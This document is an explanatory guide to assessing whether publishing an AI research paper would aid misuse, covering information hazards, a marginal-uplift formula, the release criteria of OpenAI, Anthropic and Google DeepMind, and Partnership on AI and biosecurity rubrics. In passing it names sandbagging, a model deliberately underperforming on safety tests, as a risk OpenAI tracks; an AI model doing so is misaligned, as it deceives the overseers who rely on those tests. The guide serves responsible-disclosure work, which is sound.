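# How to judge the hazard of an AI research paper before release

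## What the reviewer is asked to decide

Before a research group releases an AI paper, someone may have to judge whether publishing it would help people cause harm. Sometimes the authors make that judgement, and sometimes a colleague or an internal committee does. Biologists who study dangerous viruses, nuclear engineers and people who look for flaws in software have faced this question for longer, and they have customs about what to publish and what to keep back. AI researchers have mostly published freely, and they have only recently begun to write down criteria for restricting what they publish.

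Many of the papers at issue are dual-use research, which serves legitimate purposes but could also be used to cause harm. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) describes one case. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that its biological safety classifier, a program that screens requests, had blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus. Anthropic wrote that such research could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The proposed site was a military research institute. The laboratory work might look much the same whatever its purpose, so a reviewer needs to know the paper's subject and also have a threat model, which states who would misuse the result, how, and against whom.

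### Information hazards

Reviewers take much of their vocabulary from philosophy. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or lets someone cause it. The paper sorts these hazards by what the information consists of, and three of its types matter most for research papers.

A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Merely showing that something is possible can have the same effect. An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public. An adversary must search among countless ways of doing harm, so if defenders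 talk mainly about viral attacks, he learns that viruses are a promising place to look.

A reviewer who checks a paper only for dangerous instructions will therefore catch the data hazards and miss the rest. A paper can also be an attention hazard when everything in it is already in the literature. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models could bring people with limited training in biology up to expert level or above on computer-based tasks. The research team called their own work an attention hazard because reporting this result might draw attention to the lowered barrier. They published anyway because they thought concealment would hide a changing risk from the people who have to govern it, and they gave aggregated results without operational detail.

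Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms without assessing how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits of information, so a reviewer can infer from the label alone only that some risk exists, not how large it is. He also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

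### A paper and a deployed model

Releasing a paper creates different hazards from releasing an AI model. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps some control over it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) calls this arrangement central access. The provider can limit how fast customers use the system, forbid malicious use in its terms and keep the underlying code to itself. Once a paper is out, its authors cannot withdraw it from those who have read it, and they do not learn what readers do with it. But readers need skill, equipment and time to turn a paper into an attack, whereas a capable model may supply much of the skill on request.

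Two decisions by Anthropic in 2026 show the difference. In April the company declined to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public and instead offered it to a small group of organisations for cybersecurity testing, as Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports. In July it published research that the model had helped to produce. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the model took two challenge public keys (the openly shared halves of key pairs) for one version of the scheme, HAWK-256, and recovered keys good enough to forge signatures in a few hours on one server. HAWK was still only a candidate for standardisation, and no deployed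 system was affected. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* adds that Anthropic consulted academic experts and shared the work with US government and industry partners before publishing. The two decisions are consistent, because a user could turn the model on any number of new targets, while the paper disclosed a weakness in a scheme that nobody had yet adopted.

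The distinction no longer holds when authors attach a trained model to their paper. They are then releasing the model without the controls of central access, and the reviewer has to assess both the paper and the model.

### What a publication can contain and leave out

"The paper" usually consists of several parts. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the possible parts as basic results and insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. The table applies this list to an imagined paper on copying a person's voice. Brundage and colleagues discussed this capability as one that might be too risky to publish in full, because criminals could use it for impersonation. Trained weights are the numbers a neural network acquires in training; anyone who has them can run the network without training it again.

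| Part | In a voice-copying paper | What a misuser would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Basic results and insights | A few seconds of speech are enough to imitate a speaker | A research team able to work out the method |
| Detailed results | Network design, training settings, error rates | Programmers, recordings, computing power |
| Code | The training program | Recordings, computing power, some skill |
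| Dataset | The recordings and transcripts | A method, computing power, some skill |
| Trained weights | The finished network | Enough skill to run it |
| Ready tool | A web page that takes a clip and a script | A victim |

Different parts of a release help different groups. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a strong insight matters most to capable groups that had nearly reached it on their own. Code matters more to less capable groups, since capable ones could rebuild it from the text. Trained weights matter most to those who cannot afford training.

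There are many choices between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides them into content, timing and distribution. Authors can change the content by leaving out a part or making it less specific. Many groups already publish an algorithm's source code without the settings that make it work well, and computer security researchers often publish a proof of concept instead of a working exploit. Authors can change the timing by waiting until the people at risk have had time to prepare, or by using staged release, which means publishing parts of a result, or larger versions of a model, at intervals. They can limit distribution by sending the sensitive part only to people who meet some standard of trustworthiness.

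Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that few researchers publish fully runnable systems even when hazard is no concern, so partial release is less unusual than it may sound. They suggest assessing risk at the start of a project too, when the group can still choose a different direction. The text alone may pose little hazard and the text with weights a large one, so a reviewer at the end of the project should estimate the hazard of each version the authors could release and compare them.

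### Five factors and one formula

Five factors enter each estimate:

1. Marginal uplift: how much more harm misusers could do with the paper than with what they can already obtain. What they already have, AI models included, is the baseline.
2. Time: how soon the same result would be available without this paper.
3. Severity: how bad the harm would be, for how many people, and whether anyone could undo it.
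4. Countermeasures: anything that prevents, detects or limits the harm.
5. Benefit to defenders: how much harm the paper would help others to prevent.

One formula holds them together:

net added harm = (yearly harm added by misusers − yearly harm prevented by defenders) × years until the result would have been available anyway

Marginal uplift determines how many additional attacks succeed each year, and countermeasures reduce that number. Severity is the harm per attack, so it is a factor in both the harm a paper causes and the harm its warning prevents. Countermeasures also affect the harm prevented, because a warning prevents harm only if defenders can act on it.

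Suppose, with invented figures, that the voice-copying paper would let fraudsters steal an additional £5 million a year and help banks prevent £2 million a year of existing fraud. Suppose also that another group would reach the same result in eighteen months. The net added harm over that time is (5 − 2) × 1.5, or £4.5 million. Now suppose that the authors leave out the weights and add a detection tool, so that fraudsters steal only an additional £2.5 million a year and banks prevent £3 million. The net added harm is then (2.5 − 3) × 1.5, or minus £0.75 million, so publication reduces harm.

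The time factor multiplies both the benefit and the harm of release, so it changes the size of the net effect but not whether that effect is good or bad. If others will publish next month, the decision matters little because misusers and defenders each gain only a month. The fact that someone else will soon make the same discovery is therefore no reason to think a paper does good.

The formula treats yearly harm as constant, although misusers may act within days and defenders may need a year. A reviewer who expects such a lag can calculate each year separately and add the results. The formula also gives attackers and defenders the same waiting time. Shevlane and Dafoe consider the two groups separately, and use the term "counterfactual possession" for the case in which an attacker or defender would get the knowledge even without publication. A large technology company with its own researchers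 may well reach an insight long before a small group of fraudsters would, in which case publication helps the fraudsters much more than the company.

Shevlane and Dafoe also dispute part of what the time factor measures. They accept that misusers may discover a result themselves or pass it to one another, but they would exclude the possibility that another research group will publish it. They say researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every group assumes another will publish, each can treat its own contribution as negligible, and the result comes out anyway. The formula above estimates the effect of one decision with everyone else's conduct held fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule gives a longer waiting time and a larger estimated effect, good or bad, so reviewers should state which version they used.

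Authors already reason this way without doing the arithmetic. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people can influence which sources AI search engines cite, and acknowledges that manipulators could repurpose its methods. Its authors argued that the uplift is low because vendors already sell related services. They also expected the measurements to help defenders more than manipulators, who can buy or observe the know-how. They published the measurements but withheld the content-generation templates, which would have directly made manipulation easier. The existing market is evidence for the first argument, but the second is the authors' expectation, so a reviewer would want to know which defenders will use the measurements and for what.

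### What the formula leaves out

The reviewer is not asked to weigh the general benefits of open science. Shevlane and Dafoe list several, including economic growth, the advance of knowledge, better monitoring of scientific spending and civilian involvement in science. They stress that a paper may increase misuse on balance and still be worth publishing for such reasons, and they offer their analysis as one input to a decision about publication norms.

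Accidents are also missing. A careless user can do damage without meaning to, for instance by deploying a text generator that turns out to produce abusive language. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that much the same analysis applies to negligent users as to attackers, except that the defect is in the technology, so the researchers may be able to repair it before they publish.

The third omission is the effect of one group's decision on other groups. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that less openness could concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy research groups and nations. A laboratory may also find it convenient to call a commercial secret a hazard, and Brundage and colleagues asked those who restrict publication to state their reasons publicly so that outsiders can check them. On the other hand, a published advance may prompt rivals to hurry and neglect safety. Brundage and colleagues called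 threats of this kind important but placed them outside the scope of their report. None of these effects fits easily into an estimate of yearly harm, so a reviewer does better to record them beside the estimate.

### Why the question became pressing in AI

The 2018 report gave the question its present form. Its 26 authors, from universities, companies and non-profit groups, drew on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. They argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, let more people carry them out and introduce new ones. At the time, AI researchers who withheld a result usually did so to protect intellectual property. For areas of special concern, the authors proposed pre-publication risk assessment as a subject for study. Researchers would analyse the risks a capability would pose if it became widely available, then decide whether to publish it and in how much detail. The authors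 also asked whether this was premature.

The disagreement became public a year later, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 and prominent researchers criticised the decision. In May 2021, Partnership on AI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which made six recommendations for responsible publication and looked to biosecurity and cybersecurity as fields with longer experience.

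The problem has since reached safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for better ways to find out what dangerous things a model can do, but notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have, say, only the internet. Running or publishing such a study on weapons could breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often test harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Much other relevant data is classified. A reviewer estimating uplift in these fields therefore depends on evidence that others have had good reason to withhold.

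Later papers propose more formal procedures. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code with four disclosure levels and a procedure for ruling on information hazards. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes a stricter proposal, which would require high-risk organisations to submit their results to verification authorities before publication. Its precedents are two American laws. The Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government prohibit the publication of patent applications that bear on national security. Computer scientists sometimes work partly in public, through open code repositories, and would have to change that practice for high-risk work.

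## The criteria that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have stated

None of the three companies appears to have published full rules for deciding which papers to release. OpenAI has addressed the question in one sentence of its Charter and in the reasons it gave for particular decisions. Anthropic has addressed it in a paragraph of an essay, and one of its founders has commented on it online. Google DeepMind has described how it prepared one release, and the press has reported on its internal review. All three have written much more about when to release a model. Those documents contain the most careful definitions, but a reviewer has to adapt them before applying them to a paper.

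### What OpenAI has said about publishing

OpenAI's Charter is a short list of principles that the company adopted in 2018 and still had on its website in June 2026. In it, OpenAI commits to providing public goods, and counts most of its AI research among them. The company expects safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future, and expects sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This forecast gives a reviewer little to apply, because OpenAI did not say what counts as a concern, who judges it or how serious it must be.

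OpenAI first acted on that expectation in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which could continue a short prompt with paragraphs of fluent text. The company published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It said it feared that people would use the model maliciously, to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other groups could reproduce the work.

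The announcement therefore had a threat model and a remark about counterfactual possession, but no estimate of how much GPT-2 would add to what spammers could already do. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, by which time outsiders had replicated it. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since written that the concerns proved overblown. He also credits the episode with leading to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing models step by step. His verdict relies on hindsight, and the absence of harm after one release does not show that the risk was negligible beforehand. To learn from the case, a reviewer would need the probabilities that OpenAI had in mind in 2019, which it never gave.

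In March 2023 OpenAI added competition as a second reason for withholding details. Its technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, and OpenAI cited both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. It did not say which reason applied to which detail. It said it planned to give further details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

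### The Preparedness Framework's five tests

OpenAI's most explicit written criteria are in a document about models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides which dangerous abilities to measure before it releases a model and which safeguards each level of ability requires. Abilities that it measures for every major release are "Tracked Categories", and there are three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five of these tests:

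1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model leads to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost, using the tools available without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the comparison.
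5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm strikes at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI drew partly on a similar framework by Meta. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the 2025 version, describes the five criteria as marks of a capability that OpenAI should prepare for. The criteria are therefore meant for setting priorities, and a risk that fails one of them can still be large.

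The second test, that a risk can be measured, is the clearest example of this. OpenAI puts serious risks that it cannot yet measure rigorously into a separate group, the "Research Categories". These include help with nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. The company promises more work on threat models and measurement for these risks, and public summaries of its findings where feasible. A reviewer of a paper will often be unable to measure the harm, since nobody can run an evaluation on a paper's future readers. A reviewer who applied the test literally would then drop the risk, when the sensible response is to widen the range of the estimate.

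Under the fourth test, "new" can usefully refer to scale, actor or cost, so a paper that lets a student do something an expert laboratory may have been able to do for decades still produces a new outcome. The test's fixed baseline, however, can mislead someone reviewing a single paper. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five successive papers cuts the time a novice needs for some attack by a tenth. Each paper looks minor compared with the month before, but together they cut the time by 41 per cent, because five successive cuts of a tenth leave 59 per cent of the original time. OpenAI's fixed date helps a company tracking its own models notice this slow accumulation, but a reviewer who used it on the fifth paper would attribute the whole 41 per cent to that paper. The reviewer has to measure the paper's own marginal uplift from what misusers can obtain today, and should record the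 cumulative figure beside it as a separate entry.

Anthropic also uses a fixed date. One threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for catastrophic risks from its models, concerns AI that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

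OpenAI also excludes any capability that fails even one of its tests. The voice-copying paper imagined earlier would fail the third, because a few million pounds of additional fraud a year is far below the threshold for severe harm. Yet publishing that paper in full caused net harm in the calculation. OpenAI says that its other safety measures deal with many harms below the threshold, so this gap matters less for OpenAI than for a reviewer who relies on the tests alone.

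Critics have attacked the fifth test, which requires that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the revised framework no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new text, argues that this test is the only technical ground for leaving persuasion out, and objects that waiting until such a risk is clearly dangerous defeats the purpose of preparing. The same objection applies to papers. A method for writing more persuasive propaganda would do its damage gradually, and some of the damage could be repaired, so it would fail the test however many people it reached. When reviewing a paper, it is better to rate how reversible the harm is than to make irreversibility a condition for considering the risk.

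A further clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and that it would announce the adjustment publicly.

### Which version is in force

In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* links the decision to models that were approaching or reaching the framework's "Critical" thresholds, its highest level of danger, and notes that most of the text dates from 2023. The version of 15 April 2025 still seems to apply, as no replacement appears to have come out by late November. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its compliance with new laws, which called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In *Path to Astra*,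 dated 1 September, OpenAI judged that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to the 2025 update. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes newer practices, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next.

There is also some dispute about who applies OpenAI's criteria. Under the 2025 text, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

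### Anthropic: one category held back, the rest case by case

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three types. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, for example by making language models more efficient. Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science examines whether systems are aligned with human values and how well the training methods work. Anthropic says it generally does not publish capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

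This criterion concerns a different harm from the one that worried OpenAI in 2019. In Anthropic's view, a faster training method can be hazardous even if no criminal ever uses it, because it helps every developer build more powerful systems sooner, while methods for making those systems safe may lag behind. The formula in the previous section does not include this harm.

Anthropic extended the same reasoning to demonstrations of what its models could do. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. In effect, its rule was to consider what capabilities others would have without the release.

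Research does not always stay within its type. Anthropic discusses the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models easier to control and also makes them better products, and safety researchers have argued about whether it was safety research. Anthropic says it was. People discussing the essay online raised another case, Hyena, a network design from a Stanford group meant to process much longer texts with far less computation. Its designers credited progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, and drew on results from a line of work in which Anthropic is prominent, so research of Anthropic's third type had helped to produce research of its first type.

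Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to these examples in the same discussion. His reply is the closest thing to a publication policy that Anthropic has made public, though it is a staff member's comment with no company document behind it. He wrote that Anthropic considers no area of research safe to publish as a whole. It judges each release separately, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of advancing capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal review for information hazards. He declined to describe in detail what the company regards as safe to publish because he did not think that would be responsible.

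Given the comment, the essay should be read as saying that Anthropic leaves most capabilities work unpublished but does not automatically clear alignment work either. Olah did not list misuse as a separate factor, though a review of information hazards would presumably cover it. His reticence is reasonable, since a list of topics that worry Anthropic's reviewers would be an attention hazard, but it also means that outsiders cannot check whether the reviewers apply the two factors consistently.

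Anthropic does not seem to have published a fuller statement since, but it makes some of the same choices about other documents in its current scaling policy, in force since July 2026. It publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, after removing sensitive details such as those about training methods and partner organisations. It also aims to have credible outside parties review the reports. For AI that could help with novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying specific routes to an attack and share them with policymakers, along with recommendations for early detection. This is the restricted distribution that Whittlestone and Ovadya describe.

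### Google DeepMind: one consultation and a reported embargo

DeepMind's clearest public account of weighing hazard before a release concerns AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its genetic sequence. The company says it consulted more than 30 outside experts, in fields including biology, security and ethics, before it made the code and a large database of predictions freely available in 2021. By its account, they thought AlphaFold would not make it much easier to cause harm with proteins, because many practical obstacles would remain.

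That is a judgement of marginal uplift, and the reason given is the right kind, since a misuser who knows a protein's shape still has most of the laboratory work to do. The account is limited as evidence because DeepMind chose the experts and summarised their views, and readers cannot see how many dissented. It also concerned one system at one time, and the obstacles the experts had in mind may shrink as AI models get better at guiding laboratory work.

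Outsiders depend on journalism to learn how DeepMind decides whether to publish its other research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) summarises the report, which relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the changes were meant to protect the company's edge in AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the reported rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Work that might expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques had reportedly become particularly hard to publish. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and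 was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

A six-month embargo could reduce harm if the people at risk used the time to prepare. But DeepMind would have to warn them, and the embargo's reported purpose was to keep competitors from benefiting.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, warned that projects as important as AlphaFold might no longer come out so readily. Her warning goes further than the reports, which describe an embargo covering generative AI that might not apply to a tool for biologists. In more recent reporting on the effect on staff, Zeki Data, a firm that tracks where researchers work, told Nolan that DeepMind had hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said that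 the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. It also coincided with rivals' large pay offers, the chance to get shares in companies about to go public and frustration inside Google, all of which staff mentioned to Nolan. The figures do not show how many people left because of the embargo.

### The factors side by side

The table lists the factors each company has named and where it named them. "For models" marks a criterion the company wrote for releasing AI systems. All three companies have safety frameworks for their models.

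| Factor | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to misusers | GPT-2 announcement; for models, the net-new test | For models, thresholds for help with weapons | AlphaFold consultation |
| Availability elsewhere | GPT-2 announcement; for models, the clause on rivals' releases | First Claude model, held until public systems were close | None named |
| Severity | For models, the third test | For models, catastrophic harm | For models, its safety framework |
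| Faster AI progress | For models, the self-improvement category | Stated reason for not publishing capabilities research | None named |
| Benefit to safety | Charter | Staff comment | None named |
| Gain to competitors | GPT-4 report | Not named as a reason to withhold | Press reports on the embargo |

No company has said how it weighs factors against each other when deciding whether to release a paper. Olah's comment comes closest, since it names two things that Anthropic compares.

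### Do commercial motives pass as hazard criteria?

Critics suspect all three companies of using safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy. The suspicion is hard to test on capabilities research, because safety and profit are both reasons to withhold it. If Anthropic withholds a cheaper way to train models, it slows the field, as it says it wants to, but it also keeps an advantage over OpenAI. The same goes for the details OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. Cases where safety and profit favor different decisions are more informative.

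Some of the disputed decisions involve results that would be of little use to a misuser. The Financial Times reported, citing a single anonymous employee, that DeepMind had blocked a paper that found Google's Gemini model less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially GPT-4. The employee also said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind responded that the company does not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them after giving the affected firm a chance to fix the problem. A ranking of models by safety might tell a misuser which one to try first, but anyone can find that out by trying them. If the employee's account of the Gemini paper is accurate, reputation explains that decision better than hazard does.

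OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its economic research. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had grown more reluctant to publish findings about AI's negative effects on the economy, and that staff had left the research team over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team felt a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm of the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, as a leading AI developer, should also build solutions. A spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous. An estimate of lost jobs can't be used to attack anyone, so none of the hazard criteria in this section would justify withholding one.

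Neither company defended itself in these replies by calling the research dangerous. On the public evidence, the charge should instead be that companies seem to screen papers for commercial and reputational reasons as well as for hazard. An outsider who sees only that a paper was not published cannot tell which of these reasons stopped it.

Anthropic faces the opposite complaint, that it publishes too little of its safety research. An outside critic who looked for a written commitment to publish that work found only remarks by staff, such as company president Daniela Amodei saying on a podcast that "we publish our safety research". The critic counted about five papers in the year from a very large team, and suspected that Anthropic was keeping commercially useful safety methods to itself, especially methods for preventing misuse of its models. Others in the same discussion offered innocent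 explanations, such as that research on defeating a model's safeguards can show attackers how to do it, and that publishing a defence may help them get round it. One participant had heard that Anthropic had too few people with enough knowledge and discretion to clear papers that were probably harmless. That is hearsay, but the problem is common. When review is slow and nobody is responsible for finishing it, a harmless paper stays unpublished even though nobody has judged it hazardous.

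There is also evidence that the companies sometimes accept a commercial cost. Anthropic did not release its first Claude model to the public in 2022, although an early release would probably have brought it customers and investors. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both decisions were about models, so they don't show how either company treats papers.

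The clause about rivals' releases is harder to judge, because a company could have both commercial reasons and marginal-uplift reasons for it. Goldman and Kahn reported critics' view that competition governs the framework. OpenAI can reply that its safeguards prevent less harm once an equally dangerous system is available elsewhere. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its scaling policy, that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection applies here too, because the argument leads to a bad result if every company relies on it.

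In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the clearest public example of a company openly weighing competition. He proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree not to cross common limits until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI published internal measurements as a first step. Pachocki acknowledged that these would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Because he stated this trade-off, readers can dispute his judgment. The measurements include the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems and the range in which the company expects further leaps. Rivals could use those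 figures to decide how far to push their own training, which would count as a hazard by Anthropic's criterion.

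## Written rubrics from Partnership on AI, biosecurity and research groups

The three companies have published almost nothing that a reviewer could work through for a particular paper, but other groups have. Partnership on AI wrote recommendations for authors and conferences, biologists have had lists of worrying experiments since 2004, and several AI safety researchers have published questionnaires or secrecy rules. The rubrics differ most in which answers lead to action. A reviewer using one of them would send the imagined voice-copying paper to a special panel, and a reviewer using another would clear it without being asked about fraud.

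### Partnership on AI: reflection in proportion to contribution

Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups. In its 2021 white paper, it recommends that authors report what their paper contributes, why they did the work, what the consequences might be, and how much computation they used.

Authors first consider the size of their contribution, because a larger one needs more reflection. For an incremental advance, a short statement citing someone else's discussion of the risks may be enough, while a major breakthrough or novel application calls for a substantial discussion. Either way, authors should concentrate on the marginal capability increase, meaning what their work makes possible that earlier work did not. Otherwise, every paper that improves face recognition could include the same discussion of surveillance.

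Marginal capability increase is close to marginal uplift, but the two can differ. Suppose a group makes voice copying one per cent more accurate and also ten times cheaper to train. The scientific contribution may look incremental, yet the lower cost could bring in many more fraudsters. Partnership on AI acknowledges in a footnote that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point. It leaves such cases to a separate review, so somebody still has to notice them and refer them. It also acknowledges that authors may play down their contribution because of the rule. A reviewer can check the risk statement against the abstract, where authors have an incentive to play up their contribution.

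The amount of computation used in training suggests who could repeat the work. If training the voice-copying system cost a few hundred pounds, a small criminal group could repeat it from the description alone. If it cost millions, only large organisations could, and the trained weights would be the part to worry about. This estimate goes out of date quickly, because computation gets cheaper and later groups can copy the choices that worked. Publishing the figure also helps people replicate the work by showing them how much to budget. Some reports omit it, as OpenAI's GPT-4 report did, but an internal reviewer should ask for it even when it won't be published.

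Partnership on AI's guidance for conferences and journals separates two judgements. Ordinary peer reviewers assess how seriously the authors have engaged with the consequences of their work, much as they assess the treatment of earlier literature. A separate panel with experts from several disciplines decides whether a paper is too dangerous. The panel considers papers that someone has flagged as a significant risk and that are otherwise good enough to accept, and it looks for a way to publish them in some form, for instance by removing parts, staging the release or giving code only to vetted people.

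Partnership on AI warns the panel against judging a paper only by the severity of the risks its authors admit. Authors who expected candour to prevent publication would hide the worst risks, and even honest authors will miss some. A reviewer can follow this advice by writing down a threat model before reading the authors' own. The authors' discussion can also be an information hazard, because a good list of misuses can guide misusers. Partnership on AI suggests requiring the full discussion for review and removing parts of it before publication.

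The white paper has no fixed test for flagging a paper, but it has a provisional list of factors that might put research at a higher risk level:

- techniques that let people do something on a far larger scale than before;
- work that affects vulnerable groups or deals with protected characteristics, such as race or religion;
- a significant advance in a contentious domain;
- a radical departure from common machine-learning designs, or a paradigm shift;
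- research that enables the impersonation of humans or human capabilities;
- applications that could infringe human rights or civil liberties, or otherwise degrade institutions.

Any of these factors is a reason to scrutinize a paper more closely, but not to refuse publication. The voice-copying paper clearly meets the impersonation factor and probably the scale factor, so it would go to the panel. The "human capabilities" criterion has become less useful, because it covered a modest share of AI papers in 2021 but could now apply to most work on language models.

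The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which drew on workshops held jointly with Partnership on AI, proposes a different scale, in which the requirements for publishing a paper rise with how risky peers judge it to be. This would catch cheap but unoriginal improvements that a scale based on contribution can miss. It is harder to use, because someone has to estimate the risk before deciding how much effort to spend on estimating it. The institute also recommends recording the papers that conferences reject as too risky, along with their authors' fields and affiliations. This would let outsiders check whether reviewers treat similar papers alike, which no one can do with the companies' decisions.

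### Biosecurity: the seven experiments and the definition of concern

Biologists began with a list. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which people usually call the Fink report. It names seven classes of "experiments of concern", which would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
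2. confer resistance to useful drugs;
3. make a pathogen more harmful, or make a harmless organism harmful;
4. make a pathogen easier to transmit;
5. change the range of hosts a pathogen can infect;
6. help an agent evade diagnosis or detection;
7. enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

A single match triggers a review by people other than the scientist, ideally before the experiment begins, but the committee did not mean the list as a ban. The classes describe what an experiment would achieve, whatever organism the scientist uses, and three concern countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and detection). A scientist can usually tell from the aim of a project whether it matches. The list does not cover how much a misuser would gain or what good the work would do, so it does not help with the review that follows.

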